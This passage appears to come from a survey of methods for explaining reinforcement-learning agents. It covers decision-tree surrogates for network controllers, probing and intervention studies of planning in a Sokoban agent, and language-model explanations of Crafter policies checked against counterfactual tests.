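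A surrogate's measured fidelity to an agent's policy depends on whether it is tested on states the policy visits, states the surrogate visits when it is in control, or states chosen as important. Suppose a tree agrees with a video-streaming policy half the time when the buffer is almost empty, and always agrees otherwise. The buffer is almost empty in 1 per cent of steps when the policy is in control and in 20 per cent when the tree is. The tree's fidelity is then 99.5 per cent on the policy's states, 90 per cent on its own states and 50 per cent on low-buffer states. An operator worried about stalls needs the 50 per cent figure, but a paper could truthfully report any of the three.

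Mismatches also add up over an episode. At 98 per cent agreement per step, with independent errors, only about 13 per cent of 100-step episodes (0.98¹⁰⁰) match throughout. Real errors are seldom independent, so the share of matching episodes also depends on how the errors are distributed. In 100 such episodes, 98 per cent agreement means 200 mismatches. These could be spread two to an episode, so that no episode matches throughout, or confined to two episodes, leaving the other 98 fully matched. The share of episodes that match throughout is therefore worth reporting alongside the share of matching steps.

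### Metis on video and traffic controllers

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents Metis, a program that uses VIPER's approach, and tests it on two controllers, Pensieve and AuTO. Pensieve chooses one of six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, for each four-second chunk of video it downloads, based on quantities such as recent download speeds and the amount of video in the buffer. AuTO schedules traffic in a data centre, using one agent to set the priority, speed limit and route of each long flow and another to set queue thresholds for short flows. After fitting a tree, Metis prunes it by weighing the number of branches against the loss of accuracy.

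| Controller | Leaves in the tree | Decisions matched | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 200 | 84.3% | less than 0.6% |
| AuTO | 2,000 for each agent | 93.6% (long flows) | less than 2% |

The agent for short flows outputs continuous values, so a percentage of matching decisions does not apply to it. Pensieve's performance is scored on the viewer's experience, with penalties for stalls and abrupt changes in quality.

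The Pensieve tree performs almost as well as the network even though it makes a different choice about one time in six, so fidelity has to be measured separately from performance. If the tree's errors were independent, it would match only about five decisions in a row, on average, before the first mismatch. Meng and colleagues found that the differences were usually small, which explains why they had little effect on performance. The tree also matched the network better than LIME and LEMNA, two methods that fit simple regressions to groups of similar inputs.

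Few people will read a tree with 200 leaves, and Meng and colleagues print and interpret only its top four layers. Because the first two layers test the bitrate of the previous chunk, Meng and colleagues conclude that Pensieve relies heavily on it. They then connected this input directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network, which raised the viewer's score by 5.1 per cent on test data. This is good evidence that the previous bitrate is useful for choosing the next one, but weaker evidence that the original network relies on it, because the retrained network has a different structure and weights. A more direct test would change the previous bitrate in the original network's input and check whether the network's choices change as the tree predicts.

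Metis gives better evidence of faithfulness where its decision tree reproduces a flaw in Pensieve. Pensieve hardly ever selects bitrates of 1,200 or 2,850 kilobits per second. On a simulated link with a steady 3,000 kilobits per second, the best policy is always to choose 2,850, but Pensieve did so only 0.4 per cent of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The tree oscillated in the same way, so under these conditions, at least, it predicted a mistake that an operator would want to know about.

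Meng and colleagues then repaired the tree by repeating examples of the neglected bitrates until each made up about 1 per cent of the training data. On traces from mobile networks, the new tree scored about 1 per cent higher than Pensieve on average. Because it no longer copies Pensieve's mistake, it is a worse explanation of Pensieve than the original tree, although it is a better controller.

### Imitating an agent and performing well

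Bewley argues that researchers have to choose between these two goals. If the tree will replace the agent, only the return it earns matters. If the agent will stay in use and the tree will explain it, fidelity matters, and a tree that outperforms the agent is a bad sign because it may hide the agent's weaknesses. Bewley adapts this argument from one Zhou made about classifiers in 2004. When a classifier gets an example wrong, a surrogate can match the classifier or give the correct label, but not both.

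The conflict is worse for agents, because very different policies can earn the same return and a few rare mistakes can ruin an otherwise excellent copy. In an experiment Bewley cites, the largest trees fitted to car-driving policies matched more than 99.9 per cent of the policies' decisions on test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Bastani and colleagues prove a similar point with an artificial environment, where one simple policy disagrees with the original on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, yet earns nothing, while another disagrees on a substantial share but earns almost the full reward.

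VIPER combines the two goals. It imitates the original policy, which supplies all its training labels, but it gives low-stakes states less weight, sacrificing agreement there to protect the return. This may be why researchers classify it differently. Bewley describes it as optimising fidelity on the tree's own states, whereas the developers of Trustee, a later extraction program, list VIPER's objective as reward.

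Bewley also objects to using a tree to prove properties of the agent it was extracted from. Bastani and colleagues, for example, proved that a tree never loses at simplified Pong, after their checker found a losing case and they lengthened the paddle slightly. Bewley's objection seems misdirected here, because Bastani and colleagues present the tree as the policy to deploy and the proof as applying to that tree. The objection would be fair against anyone who used the proof to reassure people about the neural network.

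### Shortcuts in network-security models

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) presents Trustee, a method that explicitly aims for fidelity. Trustee is designed to find out whether a model has learned something sensible or has exploited an accident of its training data. It takes any trained model and replaces the labels in its training data with the model's own outputs. It then fits a tree to a random sample of this data, finds the test cases where the tree and the model disagree, adds those cases to the data with the model's outputs as labels, and repeats. From the resulting trees, it picks the one with the highest fidelity and keeps only the k branches that handle the most cases. It runs this procedure several times and returns the tree that agrees most with the others, so that the explanation depends less on any one random sample.

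A domain expert then reads the small tree. If the tree reproduces almost all of the model's outputs from two or three inputs, and the expert knows that those inputs should not be enough to determine the output, the model has probably learned a shortcut. Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to published models with public code and data, and found evidence of shortcuts, reliance on spurious correlations, and failure on unfamiliar data.

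The network-security models that Jacobs and colleagues examined are classifiers, not agents. They label traffic, for example as malware or harmless, and the label does not determine what traffic arrives next. Errors in the tree therefore do not compound as they do for Pensieve, so testing fidelity on a fixed data set is more reasonable. Trustee's scores are not directly comparable with Metis's, however. For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score, which combines the share of the tree's predictions of a label that are correct with the share of that label's true cases that the tree identifies. For numerical outputs, they use R², the share of the variation in the model's output that the tree accounts for.

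A tiny tree with high fidelity shows that a few inputs are enough to predict the model's outputs on data like the test data. The model might still be using other inputs that are correlated with them, just as an agent that tracks a key can appear to be tracking a door. Jacobs and colleagues suggest removing the suspicious input, retraining the model and extracting a new tree. The new tree shows what else a model could exploit in the data, but it describes the retrained model, not the original. They also warn that a small tree may only mean that the problem is easy, and that the absence of visible shortcuts is not enough reason to trust a model.

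### From measurements to symbols

Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025), in *SYMBXRL*, explain mobile-network agents by translating their inputs and actions into logical symbols. The symbol for a continuous measurement records the direction of change and the quarter of the range in which the new value falls. For example, inc(users, Q4) means that the number of users rose to a value in the top quarter. The symbol for a category records the new value, so toHigh(interf) means that interference is high. The action symbol sched(0, Q3, 75) means that the agent scheduled 75 per cent of the users in group 0, a number in the third quarter of the range.

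SymbXRL then counts how often each symbol occurs, which symbols occur together and which action follows which. It presents the results as charts and as a graph whose nodes are actions and whose arrows are transitions between them. In one experiment, two versions of an agent chose which of seven users to serve through a large antenna array. The graph for one version shows that 58 per cent of its decisions about a certain group scheduled as many users as it ever had, and that 90 per cent of those decisions were followed by another of the same kind. The other version's decisions were more varied.

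The explanations produced by Duttagupta and colleagues summarize what an agent usually does. Unlike a decision tree, they do not assign an action to each state, so they must be turned into predictions before their fidelity can be scored. One could hide part of the record, predict the hidden decisions from the frequencies in the rest, and compare the accuracy with that of always guessing the agent's most common action. The researchers instead assessed how clear and compact the explanations were, and whether the symbols could improve the agent's performance.

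The symbols did improve the agent's performance. Before the agent's action takes effect, a steering module searches for earlier states with similar symbols where the agent took a different action that earned more. If it finds one, it substitutes that action. Over ten test episodes with fast-moving users, steering raised the median cumulative reward by 11.76 per cent, while a tree from Metis raised it by only 0.07 per cent.

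Better control from steering does not show that the explanations are faithful. Steering needs an accurate record of which actions earned high reward in which situations, and that record can be accurate however the agent chose its actions. The same procedure could therefore improve even an agent that acted at random. Steering also raises the reward only by overriding the agent, so a large gain is evidence that the agent often chose badly, but it does not show that anyone understands why the agent made those choices.

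The comparison with Metis is misleading for the same reason. Duttagupta and colleagues suggest that Metis gains so little because it has a limited ability to capture and exploit the agent's knowledge. But a perfect copy of the agent would gain nothing, so we would expect a faithful surrogate to have a gain as small as Metis's 0.07 per cent. An unfaithful surrogate could also have earned about the same reward, so the figure does not show whether Metis is faithful.

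Steering may still be what an operator needs. In another test, the operator barred one user from service for about 500 steps. Deleting that user from the agent's choices lowered the reward. Steering enforced the ban and did better than the original agent, because it replaced the whole action with one that had worked before.

### Logic rules learned from behaviour

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract if-then rules from an agent and measure how well the rules match it. Inductive logic programming searches for a short set of logical rules that accounts for a set of examples. Here, each example pairs a description of the state with the action the agent took, and lists the other actions as ones the rules should not recommend. The researchers have to supply the vocabulary for describing the state, such as "a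 shelf ready for delivery lies to the north, one cell away". They tested the method on simulated driving, warehouse and pursuit tasks, but it would apply equally to a network controller with named inputs.

In the warehouse, robots fetch shelves and deliver them to a goal. One learned rule is to move forward when carrying nothing and a deliverable shelf is at most one cell to the north. Another is to turn right when carrying a deliverable shelf and the goal is to the east. Veronese and colleagues describe the rules as readable and apparently meaningful. But the rules are much more plausible than faithful, because their activation rate, the share of the agent's actions that they also recommend, rose only from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end.

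The match was best for picking up and putting down shelves, and for this action it remained fairly good in larger warehouses. Movements matched less well. Veronese and colleagues attribute this to the many interchangeable ways of moving; for example, three left turns have the same result as one right turn. Another possibility is that the vocabulary leaves out something the agent uses.

Even a high activation rate would need careful interpretation, because it covers only the occasions when the agent took the action the rule recommends. A rule that recommended loading in every state would score 100 per cent for loading. The learning process discourages such rules by listing the actions the agent did not take, but the score does not penalise these rules. A fuller test would also measure how often the rules recommend an action the agent does not take.

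Two further measures compare sets of rules. Semantic distance is how often they recommend different actions in the same states, and syntactic distance is how much their conditions differ. As two warehouse robots trained together, the actions in their rules became more similar, but the conditions stayed almost as different. Rules with different conditions can evidently produce similar behaviour, so even rules that closely match an agent's behaviour would not establish which conditions its network uses.

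Veronese and colleagues also scrambled details in the rules, for example by changing "carrying a deliverable shelf" to "carrying the wrong shelf". The match worsened most when they scrambled what the robot was carrying or where the deliverable shelves were. This test changes only the explanation, so it identifies what the rules depend on. Finding out what the robot depends on would require changing the robot's observations.

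### Searching the policy's own decisions

*STACHE* does not use a surrogate. It searches exhaustively for the region in which an agent's action stays the same and queries the policy itself about every state, so there is no fitting error. The search moves between states by changing one factor, such as a taxi's position on a grid, by one unit at a time.

In the taxi game, a fully trained agent that had reached its passenger chose to pick the passenger up. This decision held in a region of three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. The region was small because a pickup is possible only at the passenger's location, but the destination doesn't affect it. In another state, where the agent had to drive south to reach the passenger, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent drove north in the same state, and changing any single factor by one unit changed its action.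 A good decision can be very specific or very general, so the size of its region does not measure its quality on its own.

The search is harder to use on network controllers. Pensieve has 25 input values, most of which vary continuously, so an operator would have to divide each one into steps. Moving one value up or down a step gives up to 50 neighbouring states, and up to 1,250 more are two steps away. A shortened version of the search stops once it finds the nearest changes that alter the action, which helps if they are close by. The results also depend on how the operator divides the inputs, and they cover one decision at a time, whereas a tree covers the whole policy.

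### When agreement is enough

An extracted tree could match a controller in every state that can arise and still compute its answer differently. Network measurements make this easy to see because they are closely related. For example, the download speed of a video chunk is its size divided by its download time. Suppose a controller raises the quality whenever the last download was faster than 2 megabits per second, and ignores everything else. A tree could reproduce this using download time and the previous bitrate instead of speed. If the previous bitrate was 4,300 kilobits per second, the four-second chunk contained 17.2 megabits, so the tree would test whether it arrived in under 8.6 seconds. If the previous bitrate was 1,850 kilobits per second, the chunk contained 7.4 megabits and the limit would be 3.7 seconds.

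This tree would match the network's choices on every real download, but it would branch first on the previous bitrate, which the network does not use, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the network relies on it. Using the previous bitrate could help Pensieve, since abrupt changes of quality lower its score, but the position of this input at the top of Metis's tree does not prove that Pensieve uses it. One could test this by changing the previous bitrate in the network's input while keeping the speed and download time fixed, but no real download could produce such an input, so the test has the same weakness as blurring the ball in Pong. The alternative is to look for evidence in the network's internal activations.

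Meng and colleagues reasonably reply that network operators want to know how inputs lead to outputs and care little about how the neurons work. An operator who wants to predict when video quality will drop can use the imaginary tree above without being misled about the outcome. The reply is even stronger if the operator discards the network and runs the tree instead, because the tree's branches are then the actual computation behind each decision. Replacing the network can also save time. In Meng and colleagues' tests, a tree made decisions about 27 times faster than AuTO's network, and replacing Pensieve's network with a tree cut the extra time it took to load a web page from 9.36 seconds to 0.06.

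If the network stays in service, behavioural agreement is enough only for the conditions under which someone has measured it. A new type of traffic may separate inputs that used to vary together, and the tree and the network may then produce different outputs without warning. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their trees generalise, and that a tree restricted to visible inputs cannot faithfully capture a network with internal memory. They are less convincing when they suggest that operators could easily spot the rare wrong explanation because the explanations are concise and easy to understand. The imaginary tree is also concise and easy to understand, but an operator could not tell from it that the network never uses the previous bitrate.

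## A Sokoban agent's plan read from its internal activations

Even if a tree matches a controller's outputs, the controller may compute them differently, so some researchers examine the network's activations instead. They have done this in detail for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game that requires thinking ahead. They are testing whether the agent forms a plan and acts on it.

### The game and the agent

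In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have an open area of eight by eight squares, with four boxes and four targets. The agent gets 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

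The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a recurrent network, meaning it carries a memory from one time step to the next. The memory is laid out like the board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them based mainly on the numbers for that square and its neighbours. The network makes three passes through its layers, called ticks, before each move. The agent is "model-free", meaning nobody gave it a simulator of the game or a search procedure.

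DRC agents nevertheless behave as if they plan. For example, they solve more levels when researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives the network extra ticks of computation before the first move. But Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. They trained a DRC agent that solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels and examined its internal activations. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

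### A probe for each square

Bush and colleagues first had to guess what a plan would consist of. They chose two concepts that each apply to a single square. Agent approach direction is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square, and box push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after each episode ended.

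They then trained linear probes to predict these labels. For each square, a probe takes the list g of 32 numbers that one layer stores there, and computes a score for each value k:

score(k) = w(k) · g

The probe scores each possible value by multiplying each activation by a learned weight and adding up the results, then predicts the value with the highest score. With only 160 weights, a probe is unlikely to work out the solution to a level by itself. As a baseline, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw board instead of the activations. They also tried larger probes that receive a three-by-three patch of squares.

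On most squares the right answer is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. The researchers therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five values, which gives rare values as much weight as common ones. The table shows averages calculated from their scores for each value. Each cell lists the one-square probe's score first and the three-by-three probe's score second.

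| Input to the probe | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| Raw board (baseline) | 0.23 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.52 |

The larger patch helps the probes on activations only a little, which suggests that the network stores information about a square in the activations for that square. The baseline is weak, however, because a probe that receives only the contents of one square has no information about the walls around it, whereas the activations for that square combine information from much of the board. The gap between the baseline and the activation probes shows that the network computes something useful, but not that it plans.

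Bush and colleagues also tested the alternative that the agent stores a list of its coming moves. They trained larger probes, which took a whole layer as input, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than their baseline. The plan, if it is one, therefore resembles a map marked with arrows more than a list of moves. The arrows show where each box will go, but often not which box the agent will move first.

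### How the map changes before the first move

The researchers decoded the map after every tick while the agent stood still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes. Over the 15 ticks, the map's predictions of what the agent eventually did improved, as measured by macro F1. In individual levels, the arrows spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often along several routes at once, until they met. In one level, the arrows first led a box into a corridor where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, they switched to a longer route that kept the corridor open.

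Bush and colleagues interpret such switches as signs that the agent evaluates a route and rejects it. This can't be confirmed from the probe alone, because the probe was trained to predict the agent's eventual behaviour and outputs a prediction for every square even when the network's computation is unfinished. An arrow that soon disappears could belong to a route the network was evaluating, or it could be a wrong prediction.

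A behavioural test provides further evidence, using levels in which the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so seals off a corridor that has another box and target at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if information about the far end had to travel back along the corridor before it could affect the first push.

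### Writing a different plan into the activations

A probe can detect information that the network never uses. Suppose a network stores a box's next direction in two places, but its later layers read only one of them. A probe trained on the other copy would score perfectly, yet deleting that copy would not change the agent's moves. Testing whether the agent uses the map therefore requires intervening on the activations.

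Bush and colleagues intervened with the probes' own weights. To push a square towards the value k, they added the probe's weight vector for k to the square's activations:

g′ = g + w(k)

The researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each level with a short and a long route. In one set, the routes led the agent to the boxes. In the other, they led a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. At every step, the researchers wrote the vector for "never" into the agent's activations for the squares of the short route. They also wrote the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route until the agent had set off along it. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the whole level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

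| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path (probe / random) | Box takes the long route (probe / random) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

These results show that the agent uses the map. The researchers had marked only the start of the long way, so the agent also had to find the rest itself. But the random vectors succeeded in about 30 per cent of cases in most conditions, and their results varied widely between vectors. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the activations along the short way, regardless of what the disturbance represents.

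The interventions may have succeeded for another reason. Writing "never" on a square might make the network treat it as a wall, and the agent would then avoid the short way whether or not it had a plan. Consistent with this, the interventions worked less well when Bush and colleagues left out the "never" part, especially the interventions on the agent's own path.

A further experiment is harder to explain in this way. The researchers built 200 similar corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. They wrote a single arrow at the corridor's entrance, representing a future step by the agent into the corridor, and marked nothing as "never". In the second layer, this was highly effective in getting the agent to solve the levels, which required first pushing the nearby box out of the way. Random damage is unlikely to cause such an improvement. Adding the future step also changed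 what the agent did beforehand, as one would expect of a plan.

### The same test on ordinary levels

Bush and colleagues ran their interventions on levels designed for the purpose. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on a standard set of hard levels. They trained their own DRC agent and fitted probes for several concepts, including box and agent directions. They then changed the activations just enough to raise the probe's score for the desired answer to a chosen value. For directions, they also set the scores for the other answers to zero. The table compares how well each probe detected its concept with how often the agent's behaviour changed as intended.

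| Concept | Probe's F1 | Behaviour changed, on average | Behaviour changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of boxes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For boxes, the more lenient best-case figure counts a success if the researchers could impose at least one of the three other directions without obviously trapping the box. They introduced this figure because the agent often did not follow a change that would have made the level unsolvable.

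A probe's score can be misleading. The probe for the next box scored slightly higher than the probe for the agent's direction and not much lower than the one for boxes, yet changing its output had the intended effect in only about one case in 18. The interventions therefore provide little support for the idea that the agent uses this information to choose its next box, even though the first column alone might suggest it.

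They do not disprove it either, because an intervention can fail for technical reasons. The change may be too weak to have an effect, or so strong that the agent acts at random. Taufeeque and colleagues also altered only one square at a time, so the rest of the board still held the old plan. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually returned to a better plan of its own.

### Having a plan and searching among plans

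Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. A driver who follows a remembered route, for example, has a plan but hasn't compared it with any other. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. An agent represents a plan causally if a simple model can decode the plan from the agent's activations, and if changing those activations changes both the plan and the agent's actions to match. To search, the agent must also generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the one with the highest value.

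They found strong evidence of a causal plan. The probe for boxes correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps ahead. They found very limited evidence of search. In some levels the map showed one route and later another, but they found no sign of several plans at once or of a comparison between them.

Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for the values that the agent would need to compare plans. A probe on a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in the critic's value estimate. But a probe that received only the average activations across the board did almost as well, probably because it indirectly counted the squares that the agent would step on. Probes on single squares did worse, and their outputs showed no visible pattern of values attached to rival plans. The extra time the agent needed for a level also did not correspond to the number of positions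 that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined. The researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. Their caution is justified because the network could store values in a form that the probes missed.

Bush and colleagues, by contrast, say the agent's method resembles a search from both ends, with many routes growing in parallel. Both groups agree that the agent has a plan that affects its actions, but Bush and colleagues infer search from how the decoded map grows, while Taufeeque and colleagues require evidence that the agent compares the value of different plans. The studies are not entirely independent, since Adrià Garriga-Alonso co-wrote both.

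Taufeeque and colleagues also explain why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles the map's F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. "It paces to gain time for planning" is therefore a good explanation of why training favoured this behaviour, but it is less certain as a description of what the network computes, because a probe for whether the agent was pacing had an F1 score of only 31 per cent.

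### From probes to the network's weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the same network builds its plan. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers viewed across all the squares. The researchers identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels, in which a high value at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a certain direction.

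They first tested this by erasing what chosen channels carried from one step to the next. Erasing all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels, a fairer comparison, lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

Changing the path channels directly also redirected the agent more reliably than changing activations with the earlier probes. The best-case success rate was 86.3 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for the probes, when redirecting boxes, and 53.2 per cent, compared with 20.7 per cent, when redirecting the agent's own movements. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes had put some of their weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan. They add that the channels for the agent's movements matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and that their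 test did not separate out those moments. This may partly explain why Bush and colleagues had much more success changing the agent's path, since they intervened while it was walking freely towards the boxes.

Overwriting four channels that hold only the agent's next action gave the highest success rate, 99.7 per cent. The same overwriting would redirect even an agent that had no plan. A high success rate is therefore evidence of a plan only if the change concerns later moves or has effects beyond the next action.

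Most of the planning process can be followed in the network's weights:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by starting short stretches of path beside them.
2. Other weights extend each stretch one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, and favour going straight over turning.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so that another can grow.
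4. Where paths in different directions compete for a square, each weakens the others until the strongest is left.

Taufeeque and colleagues checked several of these steps by intervention. When they made the values at a wall positive instead of negative, the decoded route went through the wall. When they removed the connections through which "down" and "right" weaken each other, two rival routes both stayed active. They also used the account to fix a known failure. The agent could not solve zigzag levels of 16 by 16 squares or more, because the path faded as it grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

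When the agent pushes a box, its network favours a route that connects early and strongly. In normal play this is usually the shortest route, because paths grow one square at a time. The explanation "it picks the shortest route" therefore fits the agent's behaviour in ordinary levels but misdescribes the mechanism. To test it, the researchers filled the agent's memory with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter.

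These findings reopen the question of whether the agent searches, because two routes can be active at once and the network settles on one of them. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a path to a value estimate. They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Whether it also searches, by the definition in the 2024 paper, depends on what counts as evaluating an outcome. The strength of a path reflects whether it runs into a wall but not how long it is, even though every step reduces the reward. The evidence supports the claim that the agent discards blocked routes and keeps one that connects, but not the stronger claim that it compares plans by expected reward and picks the best.

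### One game and a small network

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and extension weights in four more networks trained from different random starting points. But all five are DRC networks that play Sokoban, and each has only about 1.3 million weights. The design also suits the game unusually well, because the memory has a place for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues relied on this when they probed one square at a time, and they also assumed that a weighted sum of activations would be enough to read each concept. Either assumption may not hold for other agents.

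Bush and colleagues report early evidence of similar planning in DRC agents with different numbers of layers and ticks, and in a network without memory, where the map improves from layer to layer instead of from tick to tick. They also report preliminary results from a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an environment without a grid layout.

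More fundamentally, a probe can detect only the concepts that somebody thought to look for. Examining every channel reduces this problem but does not remove it, because people still have to recognise what each channel represents, and 21 of the 96 have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the route it chooses.

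## Written explanations of Crafter agents, checked claim by claim

The plan that researchers decoded from the Sokoban agent is a grid of arrows, which few people outside the field could use. Other researchers have a language model describe an agent and answer questions about it in ordinary prose. The language model takes no part in choosing the agent's actions, so it has to infer the agent's reasons from whatever evidence it receives. In *SySLLM*, for example, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a log of 50 episodes and had it summarise the agent's whole policy. *TalkToAgent* (2025) presents a system that answers questions about a controller for a set of water tanks by passing each question to a suitable explanation tool and putting the result into words.

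Admoni (2026) observes in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that faithfulness becomes harder to assess as explanations become more abstract and fluent. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) therefore have the language model test the claims in its draft explanation on the agent before the user sees them. They call the method Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX), where XAI means explainable AI.

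### The game and the three policies

Kim and colleagues built their benchmark, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, on Crafter, a survival game that Hafner introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021). Each episode takes place in a new, randomly generated world of 64 by 64 squares, and the player sees only the nine by seven squares around it. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and survive attacks by zombies and skeletons. There are 17 actions and 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a sword. The standard reward is 1 point the first time the player unlocks each achievement in an episode, plus 0.1 for each health point regained and minus 0.1 for each one lost.

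Many achievements in Crafter depend on earlier ones. According to *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), the player needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, a stone pickaxe to collect iron and an iron pickaxe to collect diamond. Making a stone pickaxe takes wood, stone and a nearby table.

Kim and colleagues trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker's reward emphasised achievements that lead to diamonds, Item Hoarder's grew with the size of its inventory, and Pacifist's included a penalty for attacking monsters. All three are deep Q-networks without memory. They receive named quantities instead of pixels. These quantities include the contents of each visible square, the inventory and the levels of health, food and water. An experimenter can edit 104 of them and run the policy on the edited input.

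The different rewards make the policies harder to explain from knowledge of the game alone. Kim and colleagues show two policies that take the same action in the same state but follow different decision rules. Someone who knew only the rules of Crafter would probably give the same reason for both.

### From a draft to tested claims

The language model, Qwen3-32B, receives the user's question, a description of the state, the policy's action and the relative values of the best actions. FAX then works as follows:

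1. The language model plans what it needs to know and calls up to four tools. One computes Shapley scores, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs, and another summarises the five most important moments of the episode. A counterfactual tool looks for small changes to the state that change the action. A state editor makes any change the language model asks for and runs the policy.
2. The language model drafts an answer.
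3. It splits the draft into separate claims and notes the evidence for each. A claim needs testing if its only support is the Shapley scores, the episode summary or general knowledge, or if it conflicts with the state.
4. It plans up to three tests per claim, using only the counterfactual tool and the state editor, and specifies which result would contradict the claim.
5. It runs the tests and labels each claim refuted, corroborated or inconclusive.
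6. It writes the final answer, keeping corroborated claims and removing or rewriting refuted ones. It leaves out inconclusive claims or presents them as uncertain.

Kim and colleagues call the counterfactual tool and the state editor "inherently faithful" because their results come from running the policy itself. For example, the statement "in the edited state, the policy goes to sleep" is true exactly when the policy goes to sleep when run from that state. But this guarantee covers only the results, which the language model still has to interpret.

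The paper's main example is the claim that an agent made a stone pickaxe "because it prioritized gathering iron". This sounds plausible because the game requires a stone pickaxe to collect iron. To test the claim, the language model can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. FAX treats the claim as refuted if the policy still makes the pickaxe, and as corroborated if the policy does something else.

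Neither verdict is conclusive. If the policy has learned to make a stone pickaxe whenever it has the materials, removing the visible iron changes nothing and FAX rejects the claim, although iron may still be why training favoured the action. If the action does change, the policy may be reacting to whatever the editor had to put in place of the iron, such as grass or a tree. Kim and colleagues instruct the language model to change one relevant thing at a time where possible, and say it should mark tests on impossible states as inconclusive, but how well it does this depends on the model.

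### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Kim and colleagues measure faithfulness with a simulation test. A second copy of Qwen3-32B, the evaluator, reads the explanation and writes five predictions. Each consists of a claim from the explanation, an edit to the state, and the action that the policy should take in the edited state. If the claim is that the policy collects wood whenever it has none, for instance, the evaluator might empty the inventory, put a tree in front of the agent and predict that the policy will collect wood. The researchers then run the policy on each edited state, and the score is the share of predictions that exactly match the policy's action.

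The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a state and a question. Of the questions, 10 are about why the policy did something, 11 about what it would do if something changed, 10 about when it would take a certain action, and 10 about its plan. Each method answered every question three times. The evaluator also rated how informative and fluent the answers were, and the table below shows these ratings on scales from 0 to 1.

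| Method | Simulation score | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Language model using tools as it likes | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX, stopped after the draft | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
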